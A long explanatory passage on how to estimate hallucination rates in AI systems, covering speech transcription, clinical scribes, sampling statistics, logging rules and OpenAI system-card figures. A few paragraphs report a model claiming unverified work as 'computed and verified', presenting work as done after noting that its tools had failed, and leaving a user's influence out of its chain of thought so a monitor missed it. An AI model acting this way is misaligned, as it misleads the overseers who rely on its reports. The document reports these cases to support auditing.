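In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Some of that drop could be chance, because they had selected these recordings for having produced hallucinations before. But the totals imply that 125 of the 187 had done so in both earlier runs, so chance can't explain most of the drop. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November. Anyone who pooled the year's transcripts without dates or version numbers would have averaged the results of two very different systems.

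They also ran the 187 recordings through speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable hallucinations. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they had selected the recordings based on Whisper's failures. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison on a new selection from the same archive and again found hallucinations only in Whisper. They confirmed 56 by hand, 53 of them in recordings of people with aphasia, and put the rate at 0.9% or more. That rate isn't comparable with the earlier 1.4% because the new recordings were longer, averaging 39 seconds for people with aphasia and 71 for the control group, compared with 10 in the earlier study. The transcripts also date from October 2023, before the update, although the paper appeared in June 2026.

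Mei and colleagues also explain why the usual measure of transcription quality misses the problem. The word error rate is

(*S* + *I* + *D*) / *N*,

where *S*, *I* and *D* are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. In a recording of 100 words, an invented ten-word sentence about a drug the patient never took adds 0.1 to the rate. Ten harmless repetitions of "the" add exactly as much.

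An auditor doesn't need a human transcript if the recording contains no speech, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The figure is high because the experimenters used only recordings without speech, so it doesn't estimate how often Whisper hallucinates in ordinary use.

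The AphasiaBank studies don't measure prevalence in ordinary use either, since the interviews came from a research archive. Mei and colleagues cite a press report that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed over seven million doctor visits. An audit of those visits would need the audio, because the transcript alone doesn't show whether the patient said a fluent sentence or the tool invented it.

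### Clinical notes checked by clinicians

Someone with medical training has to judge whether the conversation supports each sentence of a clinical note, because the note condenses the conversation and a word-by-word comparison won't find its errors. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes based on mock consultations. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). If left uncorrected, the errors in 84 of those 191 sentences could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

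The doctors also checked whether each note left out relevant content from the transcript. 3.45% of transcript sentences should have been in the notes but were missing. Of these omissions, 17% were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations.

The method is careful, but the 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, some of them failures. It depends on which experiments were included and isn't the rate of any one system. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing each note, it produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total from all 18 experiments. With an earlier prompt it had produced 9. All seven authors also worked for Tortus AI, which was developing its own note-writing product.

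The best recent evidence from real consultations comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found hallucinations in 41, or 11.5%. In nine drafts, they judged that the hallucination posed a serious risk of harm if left uncorrected.

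The 11.5% is a share of notes and the 1.47% is a share of sentences, so the roughly eightfold difference doesn't show that the first result is worse. Depending on how the errors clustered, the 191 hallucinated sentences in the Asgari study could have affected between 1.6% and 42% of its notes, so the two results are compatible.

Taylor and colleagues also defined hallucination differently, counting a statement only if nobody had discussed its content. They put real information that the scribe misattributed, such as the spouse's medication, in a separate category, "accidental inclusions", which affected 33 notes. Under the definition used here, a false statement about the patient is a hallucination wherever its content came from. If all 33 notes count and none is among the 41 already counted, the rate rises to 20.8%.

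Other checks in clinics have been smaller. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that 6 of 68 AI-drafted notes in an orthopaedic office had critical inaccuracies, and one contained a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a rollout in which clinicians audited random notes of their own as the safety check. The California physicians also rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards and largely from memory. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies compare the notes with recorded transcripts.

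Simulated consultations don't rely on memory, because the testers know exactly what everybody said. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of 20 scribes fabricated information in such a test, and that 12 of 20 recorded the wrong drug. These figures count products, so a scribe that invented one blood test counts the same as one that invented something in every note. A hospital therefore can't use 9 in 20 as a rate per note.

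### How often people get it wrong

An error rate for AI notes is hard to judge without one for the notes doctors write themselves, which aren't very accurate either. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared clinicians' notes with recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It found that 31 notes accurately reflected the conversation on issues the patient had raised, and 21 did so on issues the clinician had raised. Most of the notes also left something out. A note can be inaccurate without containing anything invented, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 11.5%.

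The fairest comparison has the same graders review human and AI notes on the same cases. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians wrote the notes, and reviewers found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in them than in the AI notes. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, reports 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Both results suggest that AI and clinicians perform about equally well, but the samples were small and the cases were simulated.

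Asgari and colleagues describe the error rates of their best set-ups as "sub-human". The best two produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes, while an earlier study had found an average of one error per human-written note. But the human figure appears to include minor errors, so the comparison favours the AI.

### Outcomes known for only some decisions

Later outcomes are also an imperfect check, because the decision itself determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the standard example, a judge deciding bail can learn whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them.

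At the insurer, a refused customer can appeal to an independent ombudsman, who investigates the claim and checks the letter. Customers who get their money don't appeal. Suppose the assistant drafts 80,000 approvals and 20,000 refusals in a month, with hallucinations in 1,000 letters of each kind, and the insurer sends them all unchanged. Of the refused customers, 2,000 appeal, including 300 whose letters contain a hallucination, and the ombudsman finds all 300. The hallucination rate is then 15% among investigated letters, 5% among all refusals and 2% among all letters.

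An insurer that knew only the ombudsman's results couldn't infer the 2% rate from the 15% rate. If none of the other 98,000 letters contained a hallucination, the overall rate would be 0.3%, and if all of them did, it would be 98.3%. To narrow that range, the insurer needs to either make an assumption about the uninvestigated letters or gather evidence by investigating a random sample of claims, approvals included, as thoroughly as the ombudsman would. These investigations cost money and will annoy a few customers whose claims were fine. A court can't as easily do the same for bail decisions, because it would have to release people at random.

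Complaints and user reports also give a biased sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes conversations that users flagged for factual errors as especially prone to hallucination and not representative of all traffic.

### Reviewers who have already read the answer

Reading the assistant's letter before the policy affects how a reviewer interprets the policy. A reviewer who has just read that the policy excludes slow leaks looks for a clause that fits, finds one about gradual deterioration and moves on. Psychologists call this pull towards a first answer anchoring. It will normally lead reviewers to find too few hallucinations, though a reviewer who distrusts AI may find too many.

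The physicians in California had all seen the drafts they rated. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure whether this affected the ratings, so we don't know how much independent reviewers' results would have differed from 11.5%. But the physicians had been in the room, which gave them an advantage over any outside reviewer. The software that Asgari's reviewers used highlighted the transcript passages closest to each part of the note. This saves time, but it may also make an unsupported sentence seem more credible by placing a similar one beside it.

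Reviewers have to see the letter to grade it, but the insurer can ask them to read the claim and the policy and write down the relevant dates, amounts and exclusions before opening it. The insurer can also give a random half of the reviewers the letter first, and estimate the anchoring effect from the difference in how many errors the two groups find.

The insurer still needs reviewers, because its employees' edits are an unreliable record of the assistant's errors. Taylor and colleagues obtained edit data for 960 notes. The physicians had left only 15% of these untouched, yet they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so many of their edits must have been matters of taste or additions. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects the physicians more than the notes. An untouched draft is just as ambiguous,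 because it may be perfect or nobody may have read it.

Comparing the draft with the letter the employee sent has the same weakness. If the employee overlooked the invented exclusion, it appears in both documents, and the comparison counts it as correct.

### Recorded reasons and reports of work

Many records contain the system's own account of why it reached its answer. The stated reason can be true without having caused the decision. For example, an insurer's AI assistant may refuse a claim and correctly cite a lapsed policy, when the refusal actually depended on an employee's handwritten comment that the customer seemed dishonest. An auditor can usually check the stated reason against the policy text. To find out whether the comment affected the decision, the insurer would have to run the same claim several times with and without it and compare the results. This requires the stored input,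 documents and model version.

In one of OpenAI's tests of recorded reasoning, the model considers a moral question after the user has suggested an answer. GPT-5.5 often said in its chain of thought that the suggestion had influenced it. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often reasoned about the question itself and left the suggestion out, so a monitor that read only the chain of thought was less able to detect the influence. In another test, on health questions, it was GPT-5.5 that often presented its conclusion as independent of the patient's own diagnosis. A plausible chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of what caused the model's answer, and a newer model doesn't necessarily provide a more complete one.

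Reports of completed work can be false. OpenAI describes a case from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified". According to the summary by OpenAI's monitoring system, the model knew this wasn't true. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer, and that the integral supposedly behind the result had never produced it. The evidence against the claim was in the script. An auditor who had only the draft would have seen an equation described as verified, and the number itself might even have been right.

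OpenAI gives this as one of several examples and says that the absolute rates of such behaviour are low, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. Even so, the log entry for a tool call should come from the software that carried out the call, not from the model's description of it. If a letter states that the insurer checked the claims database, the database's own log shows whether it received a query and what it returned.

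An auditor who reads the chain of thought still needs to compare it with the tool results and the final response. In some tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its chain of thought that the tools weren't working and that it would disclose this, but its final response presented unverified work as done.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that systems classed as high-risk be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring once it is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's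 purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, confirms the first date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. For insurance, that list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so an assistant that drafts letters about water damage would probably not be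 high-risk.

Even a log that complies with the Act may be of little use for a hallucination audit. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act describes the purposes of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A log of times, error codes and user names might satisfy it without including any text the system generated or any document it processed.

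Six months can also be too short. If the insurer sends a refusal on 10 January, it may delete the log on 10 July. The customer could appeal in March and be rejected in May, and the ombudsman might not ask for the file until August. Data protection rules also press insurers to delete records early, because a complete decision record contains a lot of personal information.

Each party has to keep only the logs it controls. The company that supplies the assistant may hold the prompts and the model version, while the insurer holds the policy documents, the employee's edits and the outcome of the appeal. Unless both use the same case number, nobody can reconstruct the full record of a letter.

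## Estimating a rate from a sample of records

Suppose the insurer starts keeping complete decision records. In March its assistant drafts 100,000 letters, and the auditors check 1,000 of them and find hallucinations in 12. The obvious conclusion is that 1.2% of the assistant's letters contain a hallucination, which would mean 1,200 in March and about as many in April. To get that far from 1,000 letters, the insurer has to accept five premises:

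- The sampling frame contains every letter the assistant drafted.
- Chance alone decided which letters the auditors checked.
- The records are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.
- The auditors' check is accurate.
- The period to which the insurer applies the rate resembles March.

Even if all five are true, the rate is probably not exactly 1.2%, because another random 1,000 letters would have contained slightly more or fewer errors. This uncertainty is the easiest to deal with because its size can be calculated with a formula.

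### The margin of error

If the true rate is *p*, the rates found in random samples of *n* records scatter around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of it. The auditors know the rate they found, *p̂*, and want to know *p*. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that would put *p̂* within that distance, which means every value that satisfies

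(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96.

Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 12 errors in 1,000 records, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%, or from 700 to 2,100 faulty letters in March. The "95%" means that if the insurer repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

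Many textbooks give a simpler formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which here yields 0.5% to 1.9%. It calculates the standard error from the observed error rate. If the sample happens to contain too few errors, the formula also understates the uncertainty, so for rare errors the interval tends to be too low.

The width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many records the auditors check. They checked 1% of the letters here, but the width would be practically the same if they had checked the same number out of a million. Halving the width takes about four times as many records. For example, 48 errors in 4,000 records would give an interval of 0.9% to 1.6%.

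The insurer's earlier audit found 10 faulty letters in 500, or 2%, with an interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. The fall to 1.2% is weak evidence that a change such as a new prompt reduced errors, because a gap this large would appear in more than one pair of audits in five even if the true rate hadn't changed. The auditors would need to check about 3,900 records each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 2% to 1.2%.

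An auditor who makes many comparisons is also likely to find more differences that are due to chance. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares how often two models are likely to misbehave in various ways. It treats a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. An insurer that used this threshold on ten types of claim whose true rates hadn't changed could expect about one false alarm. OpenAI discloses this choice. It is reasonable for an early warning, but an insurer shouldn't pay anyone a bonus because of one such result.

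### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the auditors check 300 letters about storm damage and find nothing wrong. The simpler formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 letters are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the upper limit for a clean sample of *n* records is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the rate could still be about 1%, so if the assistant drafts 20,000 storm letters a month, up to 200 could be faulty.

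Ruling out rare errors by sampling is expensive. Under the rule, the auditors would have to check 30,000 letters and find no invented exclusions to show with the same confidence that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains one. Few insurers will pay for that, so an audit is a poor way to look for very rare, very costly errors.

A report of zero errors is of little use without the number of records checked. OpenAI reports seeing no calculator hacking in its simulated use of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had examined 100,000 responses, the upper limit on the rate would be about 3 in 100,000, but with 10,000 responses the limit would be ten times as high. In the same card, OpenAI concedes that some other error bars are misleadingly small where its monitor detected nothing. Those error bars came from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the sample itself, so a sample with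 no errors can only produce redrawn samples with no errors.

The limit also applies only to the kind of records in the sample, so the 300 clean storm letters put no limit on the error rate for theft claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar warning about alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Letters the frame leaves out

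Suppose 10,000 of March's letters went to customers of independent brokers, and a separate server stored those records. Auditors who use the main log can draw only from the other 90,000. If the assistant hallucinates in 1.2% of those and in 5% of the letters to brokers' customers, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.58%. Checking more records from the main log will only narrow the interval around 1.2%, without moving it toward 1.58%.

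The insurer can find the gap by comparing the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of decisions in its claims system. It can then sample the brokers' letters separately, or state that its rate covers only direct customers.

Privacy rules often force the second option. In its forecasts for GPT-5.6, as in the study by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI left out users who don't let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out conversations with media such as images, and sampled uniformly from the rest. The remaining conversations can't show whether the model hallucinates more often when someone uploads a photograph of a contract and asks what a clause means.

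Sampling uniformly from conversations differs from sampling uniformly from responses. If an auditor draws one response from each sampled conversation, a response in a forty-turn conversation is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as one in a two-turn conversation. If hallucinations are more common late in long conversations, the unweighted rate will be too low. To estimate the rate per response, the auditor can sample from a list of all responses, or weight each sampled response by the number of responses in its conversation.

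### Letting chance choose

Even with a complete frame, the estimate can be biased if auditors take the records that are easiest to check. The first 1,000 letters of March would miss those about a storm on the 20th. Letters with tidy files are quick to grade, but the assistant may be more likely to invent something when a document is missing. The remedy is to number the records, pick 1,000 with a random number generator, and fix the sample size before anyone sees a result.

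If auditors can't grade some of the records in a random sample, the ones they can grade may not be representative. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sampled records lack the policy text, and the auditors find 12 errors in the other 950. Dividing 12 by 950 gives an error rate of 1.3%, but this assumes that the 50 contain errors at the same rate. The rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 1.2%, if none of the 50 contain errors, to 6.2%, if all of them do. Replacing the 50 with new records would hide the problem. It is better to report how many records the auditors couldn't grade, and to recover the missing policies for at least a small random sample of them.

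In the Californian pilot of AI scribes, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes and found hallucinations in 11.5% of those. That rate applies to the other 7,189 notes only if the choice of which notes to rate was unrelated to their quality. A busy physician might skip the ratings on difficult days, or might rate a note only when something in it looks wrong. These habits would bias the rate in opposite directions.

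### Complaints and all other letters

Simple random sampling is wasteful if errors are concentrated in a small group that the insurer can identify in advance. Suppose customers complain, for whatever reason, about 2,000 of the 100,000 letters. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of these. The auditors therefore divide the frame into two groups, or strata, and randomly sample 200 letters that drew complaints and 800 that didn't.

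| | Letters in the month | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 600 |
| All others | 98,000 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 490 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 64 | 1.09% (weighted) | 1,090 |

The overall estimate weights each group's rate by its share of all letters:

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.09%.

Dividing the 64 errors by the 1,000 records gives 6.4%, almost six times too high, because complaints make up 20% of the sample but only 2% of the letters. An insurer that checked only complaints would get 30%, while ignoring them would miss more than half of the estimated errors.

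Each complaint the auditors checked represents 10 letters, and each of the others they checked represents 122.5. One more error among the checked complaints would therefore raise the estimated overall rate by 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for one more error among the others.

With stratification, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. A simple random sample would need nearly 1,700 records to be as precise. The most efficient division gives each group a share of the sample proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. Here, that would have been about 117 complaints and 883 other letters. Auditors don't know these rates in advance, but a guess based on an earlier audit is usually good enough.

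Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the larger group, where the auditors found four errors. The Wilson interval for that group's error rate runs from 0.2% to 1.3%, or from about 190 to 1,250 faulty letters. If the auditors had put nearly all their effort into complaints and checked only 100 letters from the larger group, finding one error there instead of none would have moved the overall estimate from 0.6% to 1.6%, even with weighting.

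Weighting also gives a wrong estimate if the groups and their sizes come from different days. Complaints keep arriving for months, so by summer customers might have complained about 4% of March's letters, up from 2% when the auditors drew their samples. An analyst who puts the 4% into the formula gets 1.68%, which is too high. The letters that drew later complaints were still among "all others" when the auditors sampled that group, so the 0.5% already reflects them.

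The sample within each group also has to be random. If the auditors took their 200 complaints only from those that had reached the legal department, and the true rate among all complaints was 10%, the correct overall estimate would be 0.69%. A group with no sampled records is a worse problem, because it has a weight but no rate to multiply by it. Auditors also can't weight groups without knowing their sizes. OpenAI found that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. Combining those five rates into a rate for all of ChatGPT would require the share of traffic in each area and a rate for everything else.

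OpenAI's figures for deceptive responses, a category that includes fabricated facts, suggest that dividing the rate in a high-risk group by a fixed factor can't replace weighting. On prompts resembling those that had led to deception before, GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 11.8% of cases, compared with 7.7% in general traffic. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 5.4% and 1.6%. The high-risk rate was 1.5 times the general rate for the first model and 3.4 times for the second. Applying the first ratio to GPT-5.2 Thinking would have given an estimate of 3.5% in general traffic, more than twice the rate OpenAI measured.

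### Records that fail together

Reading a policy takes longer than reading a letter. Suppose the auditors save time by picking 100 policy wordings at random and checking ten letters for each. If the assistant misreads a clause in one wording, it will probably misread it in several letters, so the tenth letter about that wording adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

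1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of records in each group. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if letters about the same wording are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all ten are always right or wrong together. With groups of 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 1,000 records then carry as much information as 1,000/1.9, or about 526, independent ones. Twelve errors still give a rate of 1.2%, but the interval widens from 0.7%–2.1% to about 0.6%–2.5%. With *ρ* = 1, the auditors would effectively have checked 100 letters.

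The best remedy is to draw letters one by one from the whole frame. The ordinary formula then works for March's letters even if the errors cluster, because the auditors no longer select ten related letters at a time. If this would require reading too many policies, the analyst can estimate *ρ* from the differences between groups or use a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

Clustering is easy to overlook when the data come in several layers. A thousand letters with seven claims each contain 7,000 claims, but if *ρ* is 0.3 within letters, those claims provide only as much information as 2,500 independent ones. The notes in the Californian pilot came from 31 physicians. Treating the notes as independent gives an interval of 8.6% to 15.3% for 41 hallucinations in 356 notes. If all the physicians rated about the same number of notes and *ρ* was 0.1 (an assumption, since nobody has published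 the value), the interval would be 7.6% to 17.1%.

Repeated runs of one prompt are also a cluster. For its tests of GPT-5.2's abilities, OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. It warns that this method can make the intervals too narrow because it leaves out much of the variation between problems. Running 100 prompts ten times each gives a good estimate for those prompts, but the sample still contains only 100 prompts.

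### The check and the calendar

We have assumed so far that the auditors always judge correctly whether a letter contains a hallucination. If they wrongly fault just one sound letter in 200, about five of the 12 errors they reported are false alarms. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would contain false alarms in the same proportion. To correct for them, the insurer first has to measure how often its auditors err.

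Preparing the records can introduce errors, for example when a company removes names and other personal details before researchers read the conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a higher estimated rate of fabricated facts on representative prompts for GPT-5.5 than for the previous model. OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal details may be causing false positives, and that the effect may differ between the two models. If so, even a comparison on the same conversations could be misleading. An auditor allowed to read a few of the originals could grade both the original and edited versions and see how often the verdict changes.

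The last premise is that April will resemble March. It fails if the insurer installs a new model, changes its policy wordings or receives many claims from a flood. After Whisper's update in late 2023, for example, most of the recordings that had produced hallucinations no longer did. The insurer should state the month and model version with the rate, and audit again after any large change.

Clustering also matters more for forecasting April's rate than for describing March's. If one outdated policy document caused eight of the 12 errors and the insurer has since replaced it, April's rate should be much lower. A different bad document could also raise it. The interval formula accounts only for random variation in which of March's letters were sampled.

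Smaller and more frequent samples would reveal such changes sooner, but they are noisy. At a true rate of 1.2%, a weekly sample of 250 letters contains three errors on average, and counts from zero to six would be unremarkable. The insurer can pool several weeks of samples to estimate the rate and use the weekly counts only to notice a jump.

### OpenAI's measurements on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

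OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the source of the August 2025 chart, applies this kind of estimate to ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI had its models respond, with web browsing on, to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and used an AI grader with web access to check the responses. OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for its predecessor, o3. Human reviewers agreed with 75% of the grader's verdicts, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did.

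The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate. If the prompts were somewhat too easy, or the grader too strict, that would affect both models, and gpt-5-thinking would probably still do much better. But the 4.5% is a good estimate of the share of false claims in ordinary use only if the prompts were representative, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it sampled them or how many there were.

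The same card shows how much the hallucination rate of a single model can vary with the prompts. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on three public sets of prompts. Two come from LongFact, a collection of questions that a language model wrote to elicit detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. The third, FActScore, consists of requests for biographies of notable people. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, at most 1.0% of the model's claims were false on each set, less than a quarter of the rate on ChatGPT prompts.

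The gap has two likely causes. Notable people and well-known concepts have plenty of web pages about them, so a model with a browser can look most things up. The grading also differed. On the public sets, o3 listed the claims relevant to the prompt, then checked them in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. Claims marked "unsure" don't count as false, which can lower the rate. The figure of about 1% false claims for GPT-5 is therefore accurate for the public test questions but not for ChatGPT.

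### From 4.5% to 1.1%

In the GPT-5.2 card four months later, GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. These numbers come second-hand from Aigazine, but its figure of 8.8% of responses for GPT-5.1 Thinking fits the 91.2% of answers without errors that OpenAI reports for that model with search on. A misread chart or a comparison without browsing is therefore unlikely to explain the difference from the earlier rates.

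| | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Representative of ChatGPT conversations | Same description |
| Grader | AI model with web access | Same description |
| A claim is wrong if it has | A minor or major error | A factual error |
| A response is wrong if it has | At least one major error | At least one major error |
| Human check of the grader | 75% agreement | None described |
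| Version of GPT-5 Thinking | The one at launch | The latest |
| Wrong claims | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Wrong responses | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The only documented change that directly affects GPT-5 Thinking is the model version. In its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI says it used the maximum reasoning effort, and the matching figure for GPT-5.1 suggests that this also applies to the December charts. The August card doesn't give the reasoning effort. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or mention the earlier rates.

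We can use these figures to narrow the possibilities. In August, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of its claims were wrong, which works out to about 7.5 claims per response, 0.34 of them wrong. If the December responses also contained 7.5 claims each, a rate of 1.1% would mean only 0.08 wrong claims per response. But 7.3% of the December responses contained at least one major error, which requires at least 0.073 wrong claims per response. Nearly every wrong claim would therefore have to be a major error in a separate response. In August, by contrast, there was about one wrong claim for every three responses, and only one response in 21 had a major error.

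The December grader may have stopped counting minor errors, which could explain this. The description omits "minor", which is weak evidence that it did. But that change would not affect the rate of major errors, which rose by half, so something else must also have changed, such as the prompts or the threshold for a major error.

Another explanation is that the grader found many more claims in each response, because the responses were longer or because it divided the text more finely. With about 31 claims per response, a rate of 1.1% means 0.34 wrong claims per response, the same as in August. Longer responses could explain both changes, because extra easy claims lower the rate per claim but add chances of a major error. This explanation is simpler, but confirming it would require the number of claims per response in December.

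Either way, the fall from 4.5% to 1.1% is not evidence that GPT-5 Thinking became four times as accurate. Comparisons within December are safer, because the models presumably faced the same prompts and grader. GPT-5.2 Thinking had major errors in 5.8% of responses, compared with 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the card, OpenAI cautiously describes the new model as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. How easily chance could produce this gap depends on the sample size, which Aigazine gives only as "thousands of prompts". With 1,000 responses per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, and with 5,000, about one time in 400.

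### The series after December 2025

OpenAI stopped publishing this kind of rate in its next system cards. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI compares it with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI reports that the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false and its responses 18% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI used flagged conversations again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July.

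OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) uses three sets of prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult questions in medicine, law and finance. OpenAI states in the card that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". The card also counts a response as wrong if it contains any factual error, whereas the two 2025 cards required a major one. The share of responses counted as wrong would therefore be higher than under the 2025 criterion, even on identical prompts.

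OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, uses the same three sets and reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all of them. In the card's section on disallowed content, OpenAI warns that scores are generally not comparable with those from earlier cards, because graders, datasets and other details change over time.

Multiplying GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate by the reductions reported for later models does not give a reliable rate for GPT-5.5, because both reductions come from conversations in which earlier models had already failed. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 0.8% of claims, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, and GPT-5.5 improved on that by another 23%, if that is what OpenAI means by claims "23% more likely to be factually correct". The product, 0.8% × 0.67 × 0.77, is about 0.4%, but the reduction on ordinary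 conversations could be much smaller or larger.

OpenAI still uses representative traffic to estimate how often its models fabricate facts, a category that excludes plain mistakes. OpenAI describes the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as very low and the grader for this category as relatively imprecise. None of the five cards from March to August 2026 contains an estimate of how often an ordinary ChatGPT response includes a plain mistake.

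## How graders err and how to correct for it

The insurer's auditors can read 1,000 letters a month but not 100,000, and testers who compare dozens of models on long answers also have too much to read, so most of them use an AI model to grade. Human and AI graders both make mistakes, and when hallucinations are rare, even a low rate of grading mistakes can produce more wrong verdicts than there are hallucinations.

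### From a long answer to a list of verdicts

Most automatic graders of long answers descend from two research systems. The first is *FActScore*, for which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. They broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Wei and colleagues introduced the second, SAFE, in 2024 with the LongFact questions. It uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia, so it can cover other subjects.

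Suppose a pipeline of this kind receives the sentence "We are sorry to tell you that your policy, which began in 2021, excludes slow leaks."

1. It splits the sentence into claims: the policy began in 2021, and the policy excludes slow leaks.
2. It drops what nobody can check, here the apology.
3. It searches for evidence, in this case the policy text.
4. It labels each claim as supported or not.
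5. It combines the labels into a rate.

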